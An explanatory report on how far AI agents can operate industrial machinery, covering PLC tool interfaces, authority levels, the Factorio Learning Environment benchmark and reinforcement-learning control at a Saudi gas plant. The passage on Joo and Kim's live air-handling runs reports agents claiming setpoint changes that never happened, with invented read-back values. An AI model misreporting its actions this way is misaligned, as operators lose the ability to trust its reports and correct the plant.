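# How far AI agents can control real machinery through software interfaces

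## What it means for an AI agent to operate a machine

An AI agent is a software system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and carries it out through tools until a task ends. Most recent agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent operates a machine when it sends commands to the machine's control software and observes the readings that come back. Software already controls much modern machinery, so the agent needs only a connection and permission to use it, not a robot body. Companies and laboratories have tried agents on a gas plant, a particle accelerator, a Mars rover, a biology laboratory and chip production, sometimes on the real equipment and sometimes only in simulation.

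Engineers call such equipment operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include factory controls, building automation and transport systems. Software errors in these systems can injure people, damage the environment or stop production, so designers build the software in layers, each with a narrow job.

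### One command, from the agent to the heater and back

*Beyond touch-based HMI* (Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for typed commands such as "Set temperature to 80 °C". An HMI, or human-machine interface, is the panel from which an operator runs a machine. The system connects language models to a Siemens programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs fixed logic and drives motors, valves and heaters many times a second.

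A language model produces only text, so developers give it tools to operate a machine. These tools are small functions, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. Hofmann and colleagues supplied three: one reads a value, one overwrites it, and one adjusts it by an amount or a percentage. For the command above, the model outputs a request for the overwriting tool with the arguments "temperature" and 80. A program around the model runs the function, which connects to the controller and changes the setpoint, a number in the controller's memory that specifies the temperature to maintain.

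In a working plant, the request would usually first pass through the supervisory software that operators use to watch the process and change its targets. This software can check whether the sender has write access (permission to change settings) and whether 80 is within the permitted range.

Below that point the language model has no further part. The PLC works in scans. In each scan it reads the sensors, evaluates its logic and sends new commands to the equipment, as *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such controllers, explains in its background section. At the next scan the PLC finds a target of 80 and a measured temperature of, say, 62. A common rule for turning that gap into heater power is

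power = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt,

where e is the target minus the measurement. The first term pushes harder the larger the gap, the second removes an error that persists, and the third damps the approach so that the temperature does not shoot past 80. The three constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ are an engineer's choice for that particular heater. The PLC's output then drives a power switch, and current flows. An interlock, for example a thermostat that cuts the current above 95 degrees, works regardless of what any software commands.

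The temperature reading returns along the same path. A probe in the heated chamber produces a small voltage, an input card converts it to a number, the PLC stores the number, and the reading tool returns it to the model as text. The agent can read back two values, the setpoint and the measured temperature. The setpoint shows 80 almost immediately, which proves only that the message arrived. The measured temperature climbs over minutes or hours, and only this value shows that the machine heated the chamber.

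Hofmann and colleagues tested only whether the right values reached the controller. They gave five models 50 commands each and compared four values in the controller, two of them text fields, with the intended ones. The scoring involved no physical process. OpenAI's GPT-5 models of August 2025 got 96 to 98% of the commands right, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, got 90%. Most of the errors came from a lost minus sign. For example, GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In another error, Qwen3-32B ran a command to add 20 twice over, and so added 40. This is a reason to use absolute targets rather than relative ones, since setting a value to 80 a second time does no harm.

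### Milliseconds below, minutes above

Plant engineers often describe the layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the machine upwards. The probe and the heater are at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the operator's supervisory screen at level 2, the systems that schedule and record production across a site at level 3, and the business networks at levels 4 and 5. Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, used this model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) to map where AI typically appears. They put predictive models, such as those that flag a failing pump, at levels 0 to 3, and language models, possibly working on data exported from the plant, at levels 4 and 5.

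Speed is one reason for that placement. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of the control literature, describe a fast inner loop that runs at millisecond rates and a language model above it that acts every few seconds or minutes. Variability is another: the same prompt can yield different outputs, and some outputs are plausible and wrong. They write the arrangement as

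u(t) = κ(x(t); θₖ),

where x is the measured state of the process, κ the fixed control rule, u the command to the equipment, and θₖ whatever the model chose at its latest call, such as a setpoint. Between calls θₖ stays put. If a call fails, the previous value stays in force and the heater goes on holding its old target, so the loss of the model does not by itself mean the loss of control.

The same notation can roughly describe the effect of the model's mistakes. Let the chosen value be the ideal one plus an error δ. If the control rule responds to its parameters without jumps, the disturbance to the equipment is at most L·|δ|, where L is a constant of the rule, and control engineers have long-standing methods for handling disturbances of limited size. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.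 The argument also needs something to keep δ small, such as a range check. If the software accepts only values from 15 to 21 degrees, a wrong setpoint is off by at most 6 degrees, though that can still be enough to spoil a product.

How much the model's slowness matters depends on the machine. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant in Korea, of the type used for industrial dry rooms. The temperature in its test chamber had a time constant of about three hours, meaning it took that long to complete nearly two-thirds of a change. A model that takes half a minute to answer is fast enough for that plant, but far too slow for a motor that the controller must correct every few milliseconds.

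The rule that language models belong in the upper layers has exceptions where the process is slow. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes 2025 work by Vyas and Mercangöz in which language-model agents chose the actuator settings directly in an industrial temperature-regulation task, with sensor readings in the prompt at each step. The more common design still divides the work by layer. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) assigns planning to agents at the production-management level and function-level commands to agents one level below, and leaves the repetitive, deterministic work to PLCs and similar software.

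People also call controllers trained by reinforcement learning AI agents, but these differ so much from language-model agents that we can infer little about one kind from evidence about the other. Developers let a program act on one process, normally in simulation, and score the results with a numerical reward. Over very many trials, the program adjusts itself towards actions that score well. The trained controller maps numerical measurements to numerical settings. It can be small enough to run in the fast layers, but it doesn't take instructions in English and must be retrained for a different plant. A language-model agent has general training and gets its knowledge of the plant from documents and prompts, so it can start on a new machine the same day, though it works more slowly and less predictably.

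### The agent loop and the machine's own language

A single command needs only one or two tool calls, but operating a machine means making such calls repeatedly. In each turn, the model selects one action, and the surrounding program validates it, executes it, and adds the result to the history the model uses to select the next action. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. When the results come from the machine itself, engineers call the loop closed, because what the agent measured affects what it does next.

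Developers used to write the link between each model and each tool by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this link. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools with their arguments, and any model that supports the protocol can call them. Hofmann and colleagues note that a factory could host its tools for reading from and writing to machines in one place and let models in every department use them. The protocol defines how a model requests an action, but the factory has to supply any checks on whether the action is wise or allowed.

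Behind the tool there is usually an older standard, which differs by industry:

- OPC UA, common in factories, presents each value in a controller as an addressable node that other programs can read, write or monitor.
- EPICS, common at accelerators, telescopes and other large physics facilities, gives every reading and setting a name on the network, so that a program can fetch or change a magnet's current by that name.
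- SECS/GEM, the standard in chip plants, defines the messages with which a factory's host computer starts a recipe on a machine (the written sequence of steps and settings) and receives its events and alarms.

None of these standards defines what a value means in a particular plant. *PLCBench* notes that one manufacturer's PLC may list a pump command under a readable name while another's lists it under a bare register number. Joo and Kim tested the effect of such differences on nine tasks from their plant's records, each containing a tempting misreading. With bare addresses and raw numbers, four open-weight models avoided the misreading in about 6% of trials. Names and units raised that to about 60%, and a written description of the plant raised it to 80%. An agent's apparent skill with a machine therefore depends in good part on how well the interface is documented.

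### A ladder of authority

Two agents with the same model and the same tools can have very different power over a machine, depending on who or what stands between the output and the equipment. Five rungs cover the range, shown here with the heater:

1. Reading. The agent fetches temperatures, alarms and logs and can change nothing.
2. Advising. The agent recommends 80 degrees, and a person decides and enters the value.
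3. Writing a plan that a person approves. The agent prepares the full command or sequence, ready to run, and a person releases it.
4. Writing within limits. The agent changes the setpoint directly, and separate software refuses any command outside a fixed list and range.
5. Acting unsupervised. The agent has write access to whatever the task needs, nobody watches or approves its commands, and only the machine's own interlocks remain.

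The rungs rank agents by what they are permitted to do, which can differ from what they are able to do. A very capable agent can stay on the second rung for years because nobody has a reason to trust it with the fourth. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of capability for industrial agents, from assistance with single tools up to agents that improve their own methods. Even at the higher levels, humans confirm or supervise high-risk operations.

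Joo and Kim's live runs show the fourth rung in practice. Every command went through checking software, which tested whether the setting was on the allowed list, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed the plant's settings, and whether the change was too large or came too soon after the last one. If the command passed, the software wrote the value, read it back and logged it. In 12 of 14 runs the agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target band. The software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received, 15 of them because they named a setting that the run did not allow. That share makes the agents look more reckless than they were, since Joo and Kim told them the goal and left them to discover the limits from the refusals. More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported setpoint changes that never took place. In one run they issued no command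 for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. An operator who relied on that account would have believed that the plant was responding badly, although the software's log showed that no changes had been made.

### Places to test an agent

Few owners let an untested agent send commands to expensive equipment, so most evidence comes from substitutes for the real machines. Writers use the names for these substitutes loosely, so it is more useful to look at what each one leaves out.

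| Test environment | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Rules that a designer chose because they make good play | Any physics that would spoil the play, and the interfaces of real machines |
| Simulator | The equations of a physical process | Effects that nobody put into the equations, and usually the real controller with its delays and faults |
| Emulator | The machine's replies to commands | The physical product: it can report a finished batch without computing whether the batch is any good |
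| Digital twin | One particular machine or plant, updated with its data | Conditions that the plant has never recorded, and faults that its sensors miss |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real controllers with their real timing, wired to a simulated process | Real heat, material, wear and damage |

Some tests fit none of these rows. Hofmann and colleagues used a real controller with no process behind it, real or simulated, which falls short of a hardware-in-the-loop test. Joo and Kim's nine tasks replayed untidy data from a working plant. A recording cannot respond to commands, so those tasks tested reading and diagnosis, and only the live runs tested operation. Researchers need to measure separately how far success in a substitute carries over to the real machine, which they call transfer.

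### How much of this is in use

The trade press has grown cautious about factories run by agents. In 2026, TechTarget, a business-technology news publisher, described industrial agents as "more coordination than control". By its account, agents help decide which fault needs attention, which technician to send and which part to order, while PLCs and existing automation run the machines. On the ladder, that is mostly reading and advising, with some routine paperwork done automatically.

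The article bases its claim that adoption in production remains limited on an unnamed qualitative study from 2026. The description fits *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven of the companies had gone no further than assistants in production, four had agents for narrow tasks, and one ran several agents together under human direction. If this is the study, it is weak support, because the interviews were about writing software and did not measure how many agents operate machines. They show that companies struggle to verify what agents produce even where tests and compilers help.

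*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications, selected from 2,341, that describe a concrete industrial agent built on a language model or a similar general-purpose model. Three-quarters of these systems were at the stage of laboratory validation or demonstration, and only 8 came with evidence close to deployment. Helping a human user was by far the most common purpose, with 71 of 230 mentions (a system could have several purposes). Control had 23 mentions, which is 10% of the total but covers about a quarter of the systems, so researchers are working on control even if plants have not yet adopted it.

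TechTarget's summary still holds for ordinary plants. Henkel and colleagues ran their search in September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but in October 2026 Ren and colleagues described industrial applications as at an early stage and often tied to predefined workflows, with particular weakness in process decisions and control. The summary could be too pessimistic, because Henkel and colleagues warn that companies may keep working deployments out of the scientific literature for confidentiality, and all of these surveys would miss them.

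## Building factories in a video game: the Factorio Learning Environment

Factorio is a computer game about building factories. The player starts on a map with iron ore, copper ore, coal and water, works by hand at first, and gradually builds drills that dig the ore, furnaces that smelt it and machines that assemble the parts. Conveyor belts carry items between the machines, and small robotic arms called inserters move items on and off the belts. One misaligned machine can block the whole factory. The usual aim is to launch a rocket. Basic electronic circuits need more than 10 machines working together, and a single rocket component needs more than 60, which together make over 1,000 items a minute.

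Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, turned the game into a test for language models. Their open-source software, FLE, replaces the mouse and screen with a Python interface of 23 functions. Ten of them read the state of the game, for example to find the nearest iron ore, and 13 change it, for example to place a drill or set an assembling machine's recipe. The agent has full write access and nobody approves its commands, since a mistake damages no real equipment. Hopkins and colleagues list about $1,300 in model fees for their experiments.

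### One production line, program by program

The *Factorio Learning Environment* website shows an agent building a production line that must make 16 iron gear wheels a minute. Each gear takes two iron plates, so the line needs 32 plates a minute. An electric drill digs 30 ore a minute, slightly too little, so the agent planned for two. One assembling machine can make 90 gears a minute, so one was enough. The agent wrote this arithmetic into its programs as comments.

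To supply power, its first program found water, placed a pump, a boiler and a steam engine, connected them with pipes and put 20 pieces of coal in the boiler. It then waited five seconds, read the engine's state from the game and checked that the engine held energy. This check is like reading a heater's measured temperature and not only its setpoint. Two more programs placed the drills, the furnaces and the assembling machine. At that point the plates were piling up in chests beside the furnaces, and nothing carried them to the assembling machine.

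The missing piece was a conveyor belt. Stripped to its core, the program for it looks like this:

```
belt = connect_entities(furnace_arm, assembler_arm, Prototype.TransportBelt)
print(belt)
```

The environment runs the program and passes each call to the game server. If the belt fits, the second line prints its details and the agent receives that text. If not, Python stops at the first line and the agent receives an error message with the line number. Here the chests blocked the belt, so the agent wrote a new program that took 351 plates out of each of two chests, removed the chests and tried the belt again. It got another error because it had overlooked a third chest at the assembler's end. The next program removed that chest, laid the belts and refuelled the boiler, and the production line reached its target.

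Programmers call this cycle of writing code, running it and reading the output a read-eval-print loop. The agent receives only what its programs print, plus any errors, so each program has to print whatever information the agent will need. The agent can store objects and functions for later use, but stored objects don't update as the game changes. If a drill stops running after the agent saves it, the agent has to query the game again to detect the change.

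### Bounded tasks and open play

FLE has two modes. In lab play, the agent gets a fixed stock of machines and materials and must build a line for one product at a required rate. In open play, it starts on a full map with the instruction to build the largest factory possible.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, has 24 lab-play tasks, although one of its charts covers only the first eight levels of complexity. The version that Hopkins and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year has 33 bounded lab-play tasks across three settings. The success rates below come from the 24-task version.

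Those 24 tasks range from producing iron ore, which takes at most two machines, to producing a late-game item that takes close to 100. The agent has 128 interactions. After each one, the software runs the factory for 60 seconds of game time without intervention and counts its output. The target is 16 units for solid items and 250 for fluids, and the agent passes if the output exceeds the target after any interaction.

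Open play has no finish line, so it needs a score without an upper limit. Hopkins and colleagues use the game's own production statistics:

score = Σ V(i)·(Pᵢ − Cᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the amount of item i that the factory has produced, Cᵢ the amount it has used up, and V(i) the item's value. Subtracting what the factory uses up prevents double counting: when ore becomes a plate, the plate's value replaces the ore's. Raw materials have fixed prices, such as 3.1 for iron ore and 3.6 for copper ore. The value of a manufactured item comes from its cheapest recipe:

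V = 1.025ⁿ⁻²·M + ln(e + 1)·√C.

Here n is the number of different ingredients, M their total value, e the energy the recipe needs and C the base cost of the ingredients. For a recipe with two ingredients worth 100 in total and an energy of 1, the first term is 100 and the second about 7, so the product is worth about 107. With four ingredients of the same total value, it would be worth about 112. The formula therefore rewards long production chains. In one example, a plastics factory's raw materials alone gave a score of 224, and turning them into 40 plastic bars a minute raised it to 352. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the energy term is there for gameplay, not physical realism, so the score is not a measure of profit or efficiency.

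The Factorio Learning Environment also counts milestones, meaning the first time an agent makes a new kind of item or completes a piece of research. An agent that mass-produces one simple item can get a high production score with few milestones.

### What the models of early 2025 could build

The first tests used six models that have long been superseded, so their scores are no guide to current systems. The table gives the average success rate over four runs of each lab-play task and the share of each model's programs that ended in an error.

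| Model | Lab-play success | Programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% | 31.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 7 of the 24 tasks. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that even the best models struggled to coordinate more than about six machines when the product had more than three ingredients, despite having 128 interactions. Product complexity limited the models more than the number of machines did, since Claude also built simple drilling lines with 10 or more machines.

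Claude, the most successful model, also had the most failed programs. It worked by trial and error, and 43% of its lines of code were print statements that showed it what had happened. GPT-4o wrote more checks into its code, and its programs failed less often. Trial and error works well in a game, where an agent loses a few seconds by misplacing a machine. On real equipment, it could waste material or trip an interlock, so a working style can succeed in the game even if it would be unacceptable in a plant.

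Many failures were spatial. Agents put machines too close together or on top of each other, left no room for belts and pipes, or misplaced inserters. These mistakes mattered most when a product needed several factory sections. One early-game item, for example, requires iron and copper smelting, a gear line, a power supply and a final assembly stage. Agents typically got the power and smelting working, then could not fit the remaining stages into the existing layout.

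The agents were also weak at repair. Even in successful lab-play runs, 56% of the steps produced an error. The agents could handle simple errors, such as a function call with the wrong arguments. When a factory ran but produced too little, they tended to check whether each machine was working but not how the machines were connected. Sometimes they misidentified the cause and dismantled a part that worked, so output fell as the run went on. They also repeated failed calls. In one run, GPT-4o made the same incorrect call in 78 consecutive steps and got the same error message each time.

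In open play, the models also had to choose their own goals. Each model had eight runs of up to 5,000 steps. Claude's median score was 293,206 and Llama's was 54,998, though they reached similar numbers of milestones (28 and 26). Both could make a variety of things once, but Claude was better at making them in quantity. Claude was also the only model that consistently invested in research. Its research gave it electric drills around step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Gemini, by contrast, spent about 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. For scale, a rocket launch takes roughly ten million units of raw material.

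The Factorio Learning Environment has no proper human baseline. Hopkins and colleagues themselves outperformed the agents in equal game time, but they do not know whether a person restricted to the Python interface could launch a rocket in a reasonable time.

### The September 2025 results

For version 0.3.0, the team tested the strongest models of September 2025 on 24 lab-play tasks. In noddybear's announcement on the forum Hacker News, *FLE v0.3*, a team member confirmed that they switch off the game's hostile creatures. The agents therefore faced a static world in which only their own actions could cause damage.

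For the first time, models completed some tasks in the harder half of the set. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The improvement is real but hard to measure, because the new results count a task as passed if any of eight attempts succeeds, while the March table averages over four attempts. The program around the model had also changed.

The kinds of error had changed. Claude Opus 4.1 made no syntax errors, and 97.7% of its errors came from misjudging the factory's current state, such as routing a belt through a square that a chest already occupied. About a fifth of GPT-5's errors were still invalid Python, though it recovered well from failures. Grok 4 often got stuck repeating the same fix.

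Many of the successes on harder tasks were only partly automatic, because agents carried materials by hand or filled chests in advance. The 60-second count is meant to catch this but often can't. In the gear-wheel example, the two chests that the agent emptied had held about 700 plates, enough to supply the line for more than 20 minutes with no drill or furnace running. The team's remedy is a higher target rate, at which manual supply would no longer keep up. On the *Factorio Learning Environment* website, the team judged that, overall, the models were "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards.

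### Games in 2026, and one model with two scores

No one appears to have published results on the Factorio tasks for any model released in 2026. It is unknown whether a current model would complete 10 of the 24 tasks or all of them, and evidence from other games can give only a rough idea.

The steepest progress has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model must infer the rules of a game it has not seen in training and plan its moves, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Humans can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on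 ARC-AGI-3*.

The same model also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the program that runs the agent loop around the model. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Context management means deciding what the model still sees when a long run produces more history than it can usefully read. A poor choice can discard the observation that revealed a rule of the game.

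A score of this kind therefore measures a model together with its interface. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing models or tracking progress since March. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to know how well one model could perform with software fitted to it. Neither figure alone predicts how GPT-6 Astra would perform with a third harness, such as a factory's control software. Better documentation of the interface also improved results in Joo and Kim's tests on plant records.

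The effect of context is not always so large. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks, tested Claude Opus 4.8 with contexts of 200,000 and one million tokens (word fragments). Over 42 tasks, the longer context added between four and six points out of 100. The agent could also keep notes in files, which probably made the shorter context less of a handicap.

In the March 2025 Factorio tests, the harness compressed everything older than 32 steps into a summary of 1,024 tokens, so an agent that placed a pump at step 10 might have had no exact record of it at step 60. Missing information may have affected the scores and caused some of what looked like poor spatial reasoning, though the agents also made spatial mistakes within a single program.

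Results from games closer to Factorio suggest that long-running management is still hard. *EdgeBench* includes OpenTTD, in which the player runs a transport company, and OpenRCT2, in which the player runs a theme park. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52 out of 100 in OpenTTD and 27.5 in OpenRCT2. GPT-5.5 scored 28 and 38, with a standard deviation of 24 points across its OpenTTD runs. In Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index*, agents have five days to run a space programme in the rocket-building game Kerbal Space Program, and are scored on how far they get through 30 missions. Kimi K3 came ninth with 10.5%, and GPT-5.5 came tenth with 8.3%. These results mostly predate GPT-6 Astra or concern weaker models, so they cannot show that the best current systems would struggle in Factorio. But they are a reason not to assume that a high ARC-AGI-3 score carries over to running a factory for days.

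### Skills that a real factory also needs

Factorio exercises four skills that production engineers use. Planning means working backwards from a target, as the agent did when it calculated that it needed two drills to make 16 gears. Raising throughput, the rate at which finished goods leave the line, means speeding up the slowest stage, because adding machines anywhere else has no effect. Debugging means finding why a line produces less than it should even though every machine shows as running. Resource allocation means dividing limited materials and time between competing uses, such as making more plates now or researching a better drill.

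FLE mostly tests these skills during construction, whereas engineers spend much of their time on factories that already exist. *Factoriax* (2026), a simplified Factorio-style simulator for reinforcement learning, allows scenarios that start with an existing factory. In one, the agent has to balance the flow through the factory. In another, a resource has run out and the agent must re-route the factory to restart production. One of the simulator's building tasks requires the agent to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units within 2,000 time steps. This limit was chosen to make hand assembly too slow, so it guards against manual shortcuts more strictly than a 60-second count does.

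The FLE team claims that the skills transfer directly to real-world problems but reports no test on a real production line. Running a chip plant, for example, requires all four skills and much that the game leaves out.

There is better evidence on how well agents do a related professional task. Engineers often test a factory design with a discrete-event simulation, a model that jumps from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing its job. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports that agents can now build valid models of this kind, at least for systems of the size it covers. The study compared two interfaces, a set of modelling commands and plain Python code. On six tasks, code used about one-thirtieth as many tokens as the commands and was at least as accurate, which supports FLE's choice of Python. The commands had the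 advantage of recording every modelling step in terms an engineer would use.

In an industrial case from the same study, three models built by agents agreed with each other but not with a published model by human experts. The disagreement led the researchers to an error in the experts' model, and once they corrected it, the agents' models matched it to within 1%. That is a more demanding result than building a gear-wheel line in a game, but the match was between simulations, and nobody had yet compared the agents' models with the output of a working factory.

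## A gas plant controlled by trained agents

Unlike the Factorio agents, the agents at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia control real machinery. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that installed them, announced in October 2025 that several agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal. Yokogawa trained them by reinforcement learning, and they contain no language model.

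### Washing acid gas out of natural gas

Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that corrodes steel. Both are called acid gases because they form acids in water. To remove them, plants usually send the raw gas up a tall column while a solution of amines, chemicals that bind acid gases, runs down. Clean gas leaves at the top. The solution, now carrying the acid gases, flows to a second column, where heat from steam drives them off, and pumps return the solution to the first column.

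Operators can get cleaner gas by pumping more amine or supplying more steam, but both use energy. With too little of either, the gas fails its purity limit. The right balance shifts with the weather and with the flow and composition of the raw gas, so a cautious operator keeps the gas purer than the limit requires. A controller that can safely run closer to the limit saves steam and pumping power.

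Yokogawa's announcement doesn't list the quantities that the agents adjust. It reports savings in amine, steam and electricity, which suggests that these quantities include the amine flow and the steam supply to the second column.

### Learning by trial in a simulator

Engineers call the trained controller's rule for choosing actions a policy. It gives an action, such as a change to a valve or a setpoint, for each state of the process. Engineers also write the formula for the reward that follows each action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

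R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut in steam earns 1 point per step and that gas outside the purity limit loses 100. The learner cuts the steam and earns a point at each of the first four steps, but at the fifth the gas fails the limit. With γ = 0.95, the discounted savings are 3.7 points and the discounted penalty is 81.5, for a total of about −78. Over many trials the policy moves away from that cut, despite the early gains. The result depends heavily on the reward formula. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, whose group developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called reward design the key to the method in a statement published by Yokogawa (2023).

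A learning agent starts in a simulator because it has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that chemical plants have quality and safety limits they must never break, and that they can rarely supply enough experimental data for training. Detailed simulators help, but they can be too slow to run the huge number of trials that many learning algorithms need.

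Yokogawa and the Nara Institute designed their algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), to learn from fewer trials. The name describes how it does so:

- "Factorial" means that it splits the policy into parts, for instance one for each valve. Ten valves with five possible moves each have nearly ten million combinations, but only 50 pairs of a valve and a move.
- "Kernel" refers to a measure of similarity. The algorithm estimates how good an action is in a new state from the results it had in similar states.
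- "Dynamic policy programming" means improving the policy in repeated rounds, with a penalty for moving far from the previous version. A few misleading trials therefore can't overturn everything learned so far.

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm reached stable control in about 30 learning iterations in simulations of distillation and similar processes. Its authors all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. An iteration can contain many simulated actions, so this doesn't mean 30 valve movements. The learning algorithm also has parameters, and tuning them takes up much of the set-up time. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* tried to reduce this tuning on a simulated chemical plant.

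### Feedback control and model-predictive control

Most control loops in a plant use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, the three-term rule that set the heater's power in the earlier example. A PID controller normally uses one measurement to adjust one valve. Someone has to set its target, and it can't balance steam use against purity. It also works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, according to Yokogawa (2022). OGN News reported that Yokogawa claimed FKDPP, in a controller it began selling in 2023, settled a process in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for automatically tuned PID.

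Model-predictive control is a stronger rival, and the best-known form of what plant engineers call advanced process control. It handles several measurements and valves together. A mathematical model predicts the effect of a series of planned moves, and at each step a computer looks for the plan with the lowest cost, for example

J = Σ (yₖ − y*)² + λ·Σ (Δuₖ)²,

where yₖ is the predicted measurement k steps ahead, y* its target, Δuₖ the planned change to the valve and λ a weight that discourages abrupt moves. The computer considers only plans that respect the plant's limits. It carries out the first move, measures again and makes a new plan.

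With reinforcement learning, most of this computing happens before deployment and very little is needed while the process runs, according to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024). That doesn't necessarily make the control better. Zhu, Castillo and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on simulated processes in *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* and found similar performance.

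Yokogawa says that advanced process control copes badly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes to the machinery, and that its own algorithm, FKDPP, can take over where it fails. Donepudi and colleagues add that an advanced control project typically takes seven to eight months, partly because engineers must deliberately disturb the plant to measure how it responds. The FKDPP algorithm itself works without predefined models, as Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article on Fadhili, says, but engineers still have to build a model of the plant to train it in.

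Model-predictive control still has the clear advantage of checking the limits every time it plans, whereas reinforcement learning of the kind in the steam example only penalises the policy during training for breaking them. A trained policy therefore needs something else in the plant to enforce the limits.

### From the simulator to the live unit

Yokogawa built a simulator of the Fadhili plant, trained the agents in it and then assessed their reliability. Engineer Live describes the simulator as high-fidelity and reports that engineers used it to test whether the agents stayed stable and within operating limits under a wide range of disturbances. The rollout on the real unit then went section by section until the agents controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa connected them to CENTUM VP, the control system that runs the plant.

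Engineer Live lists three phases: the simulator, the stepwise rollout and the integration with CENTUM VP. Yokogawa's announcement also mentions three phases, but they are all stages of the rollout. The rollout and the integration are also less clearly ordered than Engineer Live implies, because an agent needs some connection to the control system before it can control even one section.

Donepudi and colleagues describe how Yokogawa usually makes this connection. The policy runs on a separate computer, around level 3 of the Purdue model, and exchanges values with the control system through OPC, the family of standards that includes OPC UA. The control system keeps its own protections. According to Engineer Live, the existing interlocks at Fadhili stayed fully in force.

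The Fadhili agents appear to stand on the fourth rung of the ladder of authority, writing within limits. They send commands without a person approving each one, but people still supervise the plant and sometimes step in. Yokogawa reports that manual intervention has decreased significantly, but not that it has ended.

### Gains without a published baseline

In Yokogawa's initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, power use fell by around 5%, and the process became steadier. These are the companies' own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the baseline or the measurement period.

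If 10% less gas passed through the unit while the agents were in control, steam use would have fallen by roughly that much with no improvement in control. A change of season could have a similar effect. The most useful figure would be steam per unit of gas treated, compared across periods with similar weather and gas composition. It would also help to know what controlled the unit before, because saving 10% is easier against cautious manual operation than against well-tuned model-predictive control. "Amine use" is also ambiguous, because the solution circulates and the phrase could mean the amount pumped or the amount lost and replaced.

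Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* gave the same percentages in 2026 and said the detailed evaluation was still under way. Savings of this size are believable for a process that operators used to run with a margin, but nobody outside the two companies can check them yet.

### Two valves in Japan

Yokogawa was building on earlier work. In 2019 it tested the algorithm on three connected water tanks. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a simulation of a whole chemical plant, as a first step towards controlling real ones.

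The first real plant was in Yokkaichi, Japan, and belonged to the chemical company JSR (it now belongs to ENEOS Materials). One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible instead of steam. The plant's staff had tried to automate the job with conventional methods and failed.

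The engineers gave the agent authority gradually. They trained it in a simulator and checked its choices against past and live plant data. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in those they accepted, according to an ENEOS manager in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. After that, the agent moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with all alarms and interlocks active. Operators could switch it off at any time and return to conventional control.

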